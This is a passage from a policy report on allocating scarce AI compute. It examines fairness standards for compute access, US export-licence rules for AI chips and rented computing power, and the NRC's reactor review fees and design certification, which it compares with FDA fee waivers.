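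The European Commission also wants up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and private companies are to provide most of the money. Under the funding terms adopted in early 2026, the EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the countries involved must pay at least as much. Public users get computing time in return for the public money.

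Even a 17% share of a site with 100,000 chips would equal the full-time use of 17,000, about three times the number in Isambard-AI. The private owners' part is a harder problem, because they will want to sell it to whoever pays most, and a few large AI developers could easily buy all of it. As with the EU's planned chip plant, governments would have to secure places for start-ups before they commit the money.

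### Four meanings of fairness

People who run or fund these systems don't agree on how to divide access fairly. Different participants in FAIR-Compute mentioned scientific merit, equal access, shares in proportion to funding, and national priorities. Another common standard is need, which favours people who can't do their work any other way.

Lane and colleagues wrote a framework for thinking about such conflicts over a small quantum computer in the Netherlands, but most of it applies to any scarce machine. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. The law determines some claims, for example when a government has paid for half of the machine. Within the law, the host has to state its values, find where they conflict, and discuss those conflicts with the people affected before it writes the rules.

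Dividing computing time in proportion to the strength of each claim works badly when projects need a minimum amount. Suppose three projects need 100,000 hours each, only 100,000 are available, and the strengths of their claims are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. Proportional division gives them 50,000, about 33,000 and about 17,000 hours, and none can finish. A lottery that gives them chances of one-half, one-third and one-sixth keeps the same proportions and lets one project finish. Britain's tiers work roughly like such a lottery, giving the top tier a very good chance, the middle tier a moderate one and the bottom tier none.

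The Dutch host, SURF, provides computing for universities. At a workshop in February 2025, researchers, officials and SURF staff discussed the conflict between merit and equal opportunity. Choosing only the best proposals favours people who already have knowledge and equipment. One suggestion was to train many users first and give priority to the best research later. Another was to reserve the newest equipment for the most advanced work and open older equipment to learners.

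The second idea suits AI computing well, because the hardware ages quickly and a machine too slow for leading research is still good for learning. Dawn, now 117th in the world, could be used this way for years. Electricity costs limit how long this makes sense, because old chips do less work for the same power. Electricity accounts for about £2 million of DiRAC's £5.5 million yearly operating budget.

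Workshop participants also considered paid use. Many accepted it as long as the income improved the machine or otherwise helped users who couldn't pay. Others wanted SURF to earn as much as it could from a scarce resource. The first position implies that a host should sell time only while the income helps non-paying users more than the lost hours would have.

Most systems mix several of these standards:

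| System | Main standard | What else counts |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Merit | Need for a very large machine; 10% of time for newcomers |
| AIRR Gateway | Small starter allocations, with the same limit for everyone | Benefit to Britain |
| AIRR open access | Merit up to a threshold, then equal chances | National priorities; need for more compute |
| AIRR cloud pilot | National benefit and merit, with a ballot if demand is too high | The difference that support would make |
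| DiRAC | Merit | Past use of credits |
| JASMIN | Need, judged from each group's past use | No group may monopolise the machine |
| EuroHPC | Contribution, when dividing time between the EU and the hosts | Merit for researchers; quick access for small companies |
| Planned gigafactories | Contribution | Public access in return for public money |

Past use is a doubtful measure of need. A group that has never had enough computing time will have a small record, and a rule based on that record will keep its share small. Allocating by contribution does the same to countries and universities that can't afford to invest. Allocating by merit lets a newcomer with a good idea win, but reviewers look for evidence that the applicant can use a large machine, which usually comes from having used one. Small starter allocations such as Gateway's are the remedy that takes the least capacity. If 1,000 teams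 a year each used the full 10,000 hours, they would take about a fifth of Isambard-AI's capacity.

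## US export licences for AI chips and rented computing power

Much of the world can get AI chips for its researchers to use only with a licence from the US government. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the US may also need a licence to rent its chips to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the foundry rule, issues these licences for free. A company refused a licence can appeal within the bureau but has very little chance in court.

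### How the agencies decide an application

The licence requirement mainly covers chips above the performance limits in the foundry rule, such as Nvidia's H100. It also covers a band of slower chips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The first version of the controls, from October 2022, included a test of how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with chips for China that had slower links, so the bureau dropped that test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and relied on computing performance.

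The seller normally applies for the licence, stating the type of chip, the quantity, the recipient and the intended use. The bureau then has nine days to return the application, decide it or send it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president.

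Under the regulations, a licence application should be decided or reach the president within 90 days. But this limit excludes time the government spends waiting for more information from the applicant, checking on a foreign buyer or seeking assurances from another government, so an application can take much longer.

The regulations also set the policy for reviewing applications. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh the buyer, the use and the risk that somebody will divert the chips. The policy affects how many companies apply. When the bureau moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected 100 more applications a year.

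Since October 2024, foreign data-centre operators that buy often have been able to seek pre-approval by having the bureau certify a data centre as a "validated end user". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that the operator meets strict security requirements once, after which American exporters can ship to it under a general authorisation. The host government must also promise to keep the technology safe, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

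### The 2025 rule with country caps

In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its worldwide licence requirement would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, could have bought chips almost freely. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained largely shut out. Every other country would have had a cap for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the foundry rule also uses. An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,832, so the cap came to

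790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the cap, and pre-approved data-centre operators could exceed it.

The caps angered countries in the middle tier, which included Switzerland, India and Poland. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that some of them might form their own bloc instead of choosing between American and Chinese technology. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

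Many of the rule's conditions came back in another form. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the administration was applying similar security and customer checks country by country or deal by deal, for example in its agreements to supply chips to the Middle East. Individual deals can fit a country's circumstances better than a uniform cap. But they make planning harder, because a government now has to learn the US requirements through negotiation instead of looking up its cap in the rule.

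### H200 chips for China

In January 2026 the bureau opened a route for selling some AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, is within both limits at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so companies can't use this route for new chips designed for the Chinese market.

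Applications for these chips get case-by-case review if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions:

- Exports to China will not delay any order from an American customer for any of the exporter's advanced chips.
- Making the chips will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or better chips for American users.
- Sales of the chip to China and Macau, measured in total processing performance, will be no more than 50% of its sales for use in the United States since its launch.
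- The buyer has physical security, screens its own customers, and will keep military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must name the intended users from China and seven other countries.
- An independent American laboratory has tested a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's performance.

The foundry condition is hard to satisfy honestly during a shortage. TSMC makes the H200 on its 5/4 nanometre lines, which were full in the second quarter of 2026. Any wafer Nvidia uses for China could probably have gone to a company with American customers, and Nvidia can't know what TSMC would otherwise have done with it. The condition also covers only foundry capacity, although packaging and memory were the tighter constraints in 2025. Nvidia could therefore sign every certificate truthfully even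 if its Chinese orders used up packaging that AMD needed for American customers.

The volume cap still allows large exports to China. If American customers have received a million chips, Chinese customers can receive 500,000, a third of the combined total. The cap also rises with every further sale in the United States. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that it would allow about 890,000 chips. Because an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, that is 890,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range for all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

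IAPS argues that neither the US government nor the exporter can control what happens to the chips in China, so some of the benefit will reach the Chinese military. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also expects the policy to create enforcement problems. Both concerns seem justified. The main uncertainty is who will use the chips, and the bureau depends mainly on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter about that. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, which hardly anyone doubts.

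The bureau still presumes it will deny applications for more powerful chips. It presumes the same for H200s shipped to China from a third country or to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, even though American officials could inspect them more easily in Singapore.

### When renting a chip needs a licence

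Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could legally rent them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export, a view the bureau confirmed in 2014. From November 2023, the bureau restricted chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as it reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but those subsidiaries could still use chips that somebody else owned.

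The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts rented computing power by regulating the chips' destination and use, without treating the rental itself as an export. A seller needs a licence for any advanced AI chip if it knows that the chip is going to a data centre in any foreign country that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, including China. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The bureau reviews these licence applications case by case.

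The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, so in H100s or H200s the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

Data centres whose networks let them work as one count together, which stops an operator from spreading a Chinese customer over several small sites.

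The limit leaves room for serious work. In a year, 757 chips provide about 6.6 million chip-hours, 33 times what the university team wants. At 40% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, they perform

757 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose systemic risks. A Chinese company could therefore still train a large model by renting fewer chips for longer, but the licensing threshold will stop it from renting enough chips to train a leading model in a few months. Because the threshold counts chips and ignores hours, renting 10,000 chips for a week needs a licence, though it uses only a quarter of the chip-hours that 757 chips provide in a year.

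The data-centre rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau considers them less dangerous than other uses of AI.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this country licence if the seller reports the shipment, but they still have to follow the data-centre rule.

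| Who wants the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company, for a data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
| American company, for its own use in Malaysia | No, but the seller must report the shipment |
| American company, to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| Japanese company with only Japanese customers, in Japan | No |
| Japanese company, to rent 1,000 H200s in Japan to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
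| Chinese company's subsidiary, in any foreign country | Yes |

Data centres inside the United States appear to be outside the rule, because installing a chip there is not an export. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent computing power in the United States that it can't rent in Malaysia. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote use of American technology directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

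### A Malaysian data centre with a mixed customer list

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre in the state of Johor already has 4,000 H200s and rents them all out.

| Customer | Chips | Do they count towards the 758? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | 1,000 | No |
| American software company | 1,400 | No |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer | 500 | Yes |
| Games company in Shenzhen | 300 | Yes |
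| Chinese online shop, for product recommendations | 800 | No, as long as it uses them only for that |

The Singapore subsidiary counts because its ultimate parent is Chinese. Neither it nor the games company exceeds the limit alone, but together they have 800 chips, with a total processing performance of about 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as an aggregate, but the opening summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own limit. A careful operator would add the two customers' totals together.

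The operator could then take 43 chips back from the two customers and avoid needing a licence. To keep serving both in full, it must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The regulations allow the government 90 days to decide an application, so an operator could count on an answer in time only if it applied on the day the rule took effect and the review period was never paused.

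The operator has to keep monitoring its customers. If the online shop starts training a language model on its 800 chips, the shop loses the exemption, which puts the data centre far over the limit. If the Malaysian bank leaves, the operator can't simply give the bank's chips to the Beijing developer.

Suppose the data centre orders another 1,000 H200s for the bank. The seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, even though no Chinese company is involved. A 30-day transition clause covers some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect. If the American software company bought the 1,000 chips for its own use and put them in the same building, the seller would only have to file a report. This gives American companies a clear advantage over Malaysian ones in building data centres in Malaysia.

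A data centre's customer list may not show who is really using the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The owner of such a data centre might see only Speedmatrix's name on the contract.

The Malaysian government asked Washington how the licences would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told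 parliament that officials lacked proper records of who buys the chips and that he had asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). The bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that rely on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*.

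### What a refused applicant can do

If the government intends to refuse a licence, the bureau must tell the applicant within five days of that decision and give the reasons and the legal basis. It must also describe any changes that might make the export acceptable. It can leave out details that would harm national security or foreign policy, so the explanation may be only a general statement about risk.

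The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless the bureau changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal to the under secretary of commerce, who can decide without a hearing, only has to answer within a reasonable time, and makes the final decision. The under secretary also runs the bureau that refused the licence. INCITE's appeals work similarly, but they concern free computing time, whereas a licence decides whether a company may sell its own product.

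In most areas of American government, the company could next go to court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, and a judge could overturn a decision that was arbitrary or ignored the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from that part of the law. It also exempts them from the duty to publish draft rules and consider comments before making them final. The bureau used this exemption to make the January rule final from the start. It issued the November rule in the same way but invited comments afterwards, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

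A company can still go to court on two narrow grounds, by arguing that the bureau has plainly exceeded its legal powers or that it has violated the Constitution. In 1988 a federal appeals court accepted the first argument in a case under an earlier export law, because an official had reversed a judge's decision when the statute didn't allow it. Such claims rarely succeed. In 2022 the same court refused to suspend the blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the bureau had linked to forced labour, because the company had not shown a clear violation of the law.

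A constitutional challenge is also difficult. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farms in Oregon. But Ralls already owned the wind farms, while a company applying for an export licence has no comparable property to protect. Courts have also long held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries.

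A data-centre operator that thinks the November rule is unlawful could try the first route, arguing that Congress gave the bureau power over goods, software and technology but not over the rental of computing power. It could cite the House bill as evidence. The bureau would answer that it is regulating the use of the chips, which are goods. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about earlier data-centre deals contestable, but a court would require a clear violation, and a contestable reading of the law usually isn't one.

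### Secrecy and speed against discretion

Defenders of this system have two good arguments for secrecy. First, the evidence against a buyer may come from a spy or an intercepted message, and a detailed refusal could show the buyer how the government found out. Second, smugglers could use published reasons to design a better front company.

The other argument is that the bureau needs to act quickly, because buyers can stockpile chips between the publication of a draft rule and the date the final version takes effect. The November rule was published on 16 November and took effect three days later. A lawsuit could outlast the roughly two years in which a leading AI chip is most useful, and if a judge let the export go ahead in the meantime, the government could not get the chips back even if it later won.

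These arguments justify withholding some evidence and acting without warning in urgent cases, but not vague rules or a lack of deadlines. The bureau's guidance of May 2026 let "bona fide operators" of existing data centres keep using their chips for now. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance neither defined that term nor gave a timetable. Defining it would have revealed no secrets. Courts can also examine classified evidence in private, as they do in other national security cases.

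The bureau's wide discretion makes its policy hard to predict. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia in a letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with the existing limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Three months later, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump, the government said it would grant the licences. The meeting may not have changed the decision, but a small chip company could not have arranged one. Licence applications are confidential by law, so outsiders can't check whether the bureau treats similar companies alike.

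It isn't always clear who makes the policy either. In a press release, BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Neither body normally reviews licence applications.

Published figures on processing times cover all kinds of goods, not just AI chips. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, told Congress in 2023 that applications had taken an average of 43 days the previous year, and those for China 77 days. Reuters later reported an overall average of 33 days for fiscal year 2023, with a refusal rate of 2%. The law sets a non-binding goal of 30 days.

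These times were reasonable, and the procedure was much faster than INCITE's yearly competition. But Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people sue an agency over unreasonable delays, but licence applicants can't use it to do so. The November rule will add applications from five countries to the queue. Delay harms small companies most. A large cloud provider can use its other sites while it waits, but a new Malaysian data centre may have to make loan payments on an empty building.

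### Free licences and a 25% tariff

The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Taxpayers therefore pay for the review, which helps small exporters. But since 2025 the government has taken, or tried to take, a share of the income from some of the exports it permits.

In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it. In December Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% share of the revenue.

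The January 2026 arrangement gets this money through a tariff. The day before the new licence policy took effect, the White House announced a 25% tariff on imported chips with the same performance limits. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China, but the testing condition requires a laboratory to test them there.

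The government has a respectable legal argument that the tariff is not a licence fee. The importer owes it because chips have entered the country, and pays it to customs, not the bureau. A refused applicant pays nothing. The tariff also rests on a different law, the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this law allowed the president to charge fees on imported oil.

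In substance, though, the tariff is a price for permission to export. An exporter can't use the licence without testing the chips in the United States, it can't test them there without importing them, and the rate is the one the president had announced as the government's share. The amount also has nothing to do with the cost of reviewing applications. If exporters sold 890,000 H200s to China and each was worth $30,000 at customs, the tariff would raise

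890,000 × $30,000 × 0.25 ≈ $6.7 billion.

The bureau's budget for fiscal year 2024 was $191 million. Even if all of it went to processing about 38,000 applications a year, each application would cost about $5,000, less than the $7,500 tariff on a single H200.

The Constitution also forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect the services the exporter used. An explicit 25% charge on exports would probably fail for the same reason. A tariff on imports is legally safer, though a court might question whether chips that enter the country only for testing count as ordinary imports. Customs disputes have their own court, so the limits on judicial review in export law would not block a challenge to the tariff. But the companies with the best claim to sue are those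 that pay the tariff, and they may be reluctant to do so because they will soon need another licence.

The payments also give the government a financial interest in its own security decisions. When officials refuse an H200 application, the government now forgoes a quarter of the shipment's value. In March 2026 the administration was also considering whether to require countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips to invest in American AI data centres or provide security guarantees, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. Unlike a security guarantee, an investment in an American data centre would not reduce the risk that somebody misuses the chips, and only rich buyers could make one.

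## Review fees and certified designs in nuclear reactor licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, charges companies by the hour to review the safety of reactors they want to build. It can also certify a reactor design once so that companies can build it at many sites. Exporters pay nothing for the review of a chip licence. The foundry rule approves chip designers in advance, but no government yet certifies the design of an AI chip or bills a developer for the review of a training run. The NRC's decades of experience with fees and certificates give some idea of what such a system would cost and how long approval would take.

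### What the NRC charges

By law, the NRC must recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, except for some activities that Congress excludes. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists a budget of $971.5 million. Fees must cover $818.8 million (84%) of that, and taxpayers pay the rest.

Service fees, charged for work on a particular application or inspection, should bring in $188.2 million. The other $630.6 million comes from annual fees on licence holders. Each of the 95 operating power reactors owes about $5.9 million a year, including a charge for spent fuel storage and decommissioning.

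The standard hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 in August 2026. The NRC calculates it by dividing the cost of its staff and overheads by the hours its staff spend directly on regulatory work:

$788.9 million ÷ 2.343 million hours ≈ $337.

Less than half of that money pays the people who do the direct work. When some of them leave, the overheads are spread over fewer working hours, so applicants pay more per hour. In 2026 the total cost fell by 3%, but the hourly rate rose by 6%, mainly because the NRC expected to lose the equivalent of 121 full-time staff.

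The ADVANCE Act of 2024 created a reduced rate, now $154, for companies that apply to license advanced reactors, meaning new designs that improve substantially on existing ones. The rate covers the salaries of the reactor staff but not overheads, which taxpayers cover. Introductory meetings are free, but the NRC starts charging once technical discussions begin.

### A bill for one design

Six past design certifications took NRC staff an average of 179,395 hours, according to NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025). At today's rates, a review of that length would cost

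179,395 × $337 ≈ $60.5 million, or 179,395 × $154 ≈ $27.6 million.

Since 1 October 2026, the NRC has capped its fees. For a design with no earlier approvals, it can charge at most $33.6 million at the standard rate or $17.0 million at the reduced rate. It sets a lower cap if an application looks simpler than most, and raises the cap only if the applicant causes substantial delay or extra work that a diligent applicant could have avoided.

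The two caps appear to assume the same number of staff hours and the same contractor costs, so the difference between them gives the hours:

($33.566 million − $16.968 million) ÷ ($337 − $154) ≈ 90,700.

That leaves $3 million for contractors. The NRC therefore plans to certify a new design in half the average time it took to certify the past six, and faster than any of them.

| Review | Staff hours | Fee at $337 | Fee at $154 |
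|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest of the six | 108,000 | $36.4 million | $16.6 million |
| Average | 179,395 | $60.5 million | $27.6 million |
| Longest | 257,104 | $86.6 million | $39.6 million |
| Cap, including contractors | about 90,700 | $33.6 million | $17.0 million |

### What a certificate settles

The NRC certifies a reactor design by writing it into its regulations after a safety review and public comment. Opponents of a plant that uses the design can't reopen the settled questions at the plant's licensing hearing. The NRC can demand changes to the design only on limited grounds, mainly that public safety requires them.

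The certificate covers nearly the whole plant but not a particular site. Each builder still needs a licence, for which the NRC reviews earthquake and flood risks, cooling water, emergency plans, environmental effects and the company's ability to run a reactor. Before loading fuel, the owner must also show through specified inspections and tests that the finished plant matches the design.

A reactor's owner needs the NRC's permission to depart from the most important parts of a certified design, but it can change many other details without asking if the change passes published safety tests and the owner keeps a record. The designer can also have the certificate itself amended, for up to $9.1 million. The NRC has extended the life of certificates from 15 years to 40.

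Certification saves on fees only if several companies build the same design. The cap on fees for a licence to build and operate a plant is $30.1 million without earlier approvals and $21.0 million with a certified design, a saving of $9.1 million a plant. A certification that costs $33.6 million at the standard rate would therefore pay for itself with the fourth plant. This estimate is rough because actual fees may be well below the caps.

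There is little American evidence on whether that promise holds. The NRC has certified seven designs since the mid-1990s, but companies have completed only two US reactors using them, both of the same design and both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle's expansion cost more than $30 billion, so review fees can't be the main reason companies didn't build more.

### NuScale's six years

NuScale, an Oregon company, designed a small reactor that cools itself by natural circulation. In a statement on Business Wire, the company said it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing its application. The NRC received the application on 6 January 2017, according to its *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, and finished the safety review in August 2020. It then had to write a regulation to certify the design, which it did in January 2023, McDermott (2023)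 reported.

The review took more than a quarter of a million staff hours and cost NuScale about $70 million in fees, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*. NuScale would have paid at most $17 million under the new cap if it had qualified for the reduced rate. The NRC would have had to work about 160,000 extra hours without charging, unless NuScale was at fault for them.

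The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) acknowledges that both NuScale and the NRC contributed to the cost of the review. NuScale applied before it had finished designing the pipes or testing a new valve for the emergency cooling system, and the tests led to redesigns that the staff had to review. The NRC kept to its 42-month schedule for the safety review, but it never gave NuScale a cost estimate and did not notice early enough that it had exceeded its internal estimates.

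NuScale later asked for a formal way to appeal when applicants and staff disagree about what the rules require. The staff refused, saying that applicants can already take a dispute to senior managers or the commissioners and that a formal process would use more time and money. Applicants can dispute a bill or a fee cap by sending a form to the NRC's chief financial officer within 45 days.

Even after six years, the certificate left three technical questions for the first builder to answer, including whether the steam generator's tubes would withstand certain oscillations in the flow of water. By then NuScale had also moved on from the certified 50-megawatt module, which nobody has built, to one of 77 megawatts. NuScale sought a standard design approval for the larger module. NRC staff can grant this kind of approval without writing a regulation, but it gives less protection against later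 challenges. The NRC approved the larger design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

### Deadlines and other reforms

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for those on keeping existing reactors running, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He also ordered it to finish revising its regulations within 18 months. In March 2026 officials expected to meet that deadline, which fell on 23 November 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the NRC planned to issue many of the final rules in 2027, including the main one on reactor licensing, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

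The NRC has adopted fee caps meant to enforce its 12- and 18-month deadlines, but has left the deadlines themselves to a later rule. Once they are set, it will stop charging an applicant when a deadline passes, unless the applicant caused the delay.

Another reform shortens the hearings at which opponents can contest a licence. The NRC used to wait until its staff had finished the technical review before starting a hearing, but it will now start soon after it accepts that there is an issue to decide. It aims to complete most hearings within about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

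The NRC has also made it easier for applicants to rely on an earlier authorisation from the Department of Energy or the Department of War for a demonstration reactor. This could avoid much repeated work. It also gives more weight to departments that are promoting new reactors, although Congress created the NRC in the 1970s to separate regulation from promotion.

### Do fees keep newcomers out?

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that supports new reactors, argued that open-ended fees are a barrier because applicants must pay them before earning any revenue. The burden is heaviest for companies with little capital and for unusual customers such as small towns. New kinds of reactor also need more review because the NRC wrote its rules for conventional ones.

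The NRC replies that most of the cost of getting a licence comes from things other than its review fees. Some people had taken an $800 million estimate for one advanced reactor project to be the price of a licence. In *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), the NRC pointed out that most of that sum was the designer's own spending on development and testing.

NuScale's figures support the NRC's position. The company paid $70 million in fees, about an eighth of the total cost of preparing the application and having it reviewed. Delay can cost as much as the fees. A company with 300 employees, each costing $200,000 a year, spends $60 million on staff for every extra year of review.

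But for a small company, the uncertainty of the bill matters as well as its average size. Investors may accept a known cost of $17 million and refuse an unknown one that could reach $70 million. The caps reduce this uncertainty, but they don't cover the technical discussions before an application, when a start-up often has the least money.

NuScale also received federal support that few applicants get, while the government was charging it review fees. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval to more than $400 million of federal funding since 2014.

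### How drug regulation helps applicants who cannot pay

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers more systematic fee relief. In fiscal year 2026 it charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that required clinical data. It waives this fee for the first application from a company that has fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, and no drug on the market. It also charges no application fee for a drug that treats only a rare disease, generally one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Other companies can request a waiver if their limited resources would make the fee a serious barrier to innovation.

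The small-company waiver depends on who is applying, while the rare-disease exemption depends on what the product is for. A large company can therefore get a free review for a drug that would earn little, and a small company can get its first review free even if it hopes to earn billions. The FDA sets its fees to raise a target sum, so companies that pay cover much of the cost of reviews for those that don't.

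The NRC's fee relief is less well targeted. The agency generally exempts non-profit educational institutions, which helps universities with research reactors. It also limits annual fees to $5,800 or $1,100 for small businesses that hold licences for radioactive materials, but this does not help a start-up designing a power reactor. The reduced hourly rate depends on the type of reactor, not the applicant's means, so TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, gets the same discount as a company about to run out of money.

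### Does the industry's money buy lenient regulation?

A regulator that depends on an industry's fees may start to treat the industry as its customer. This is a reasonable worry about the NRC, which gets $527.6 million in annual fees from operating power reactors, nearly two-thirds of all that it collects.

However, Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and a company owes the hourly fee whether or not the NRC approves its application. Without a cap, hourly billing gives the regulator a reason to take too long rather than to be lenient. The NRC depends more on how much work it has. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance found that the NRC's staff was cut by 25% after plants closed and applications ran short, just as the agency needed expertise in new kinds of reactor.

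Evidence from drug regulation suggests that deadlines deserve more attention than fees. Congress introduced drug fees in 1992 in return for faster reviews. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data.

The NRC's caps could create similar pressure. Companies and other commenters told the NRC that staff might avoid work that could take a review over its cap. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supported fee reform in general but asked the NRC to drop the caps (*NIA Public Comments*). The NRC answered that caps will make staff find serious safety issues earlier, and promised to finish any review that goes over its cap. That promise matters a lot because the cap for a new design covers fewer hours than any of the six past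 certifications took. If the expected savings don't appear, taxpayers will have to pay for the extra work or reviewers will have to do less.

Public funding wouldn't guarantee independence either. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term was due to end in 2029. A president who can remove commissioners and set deadlines for the NRC probably has more influence over it than any company that pays its fees.

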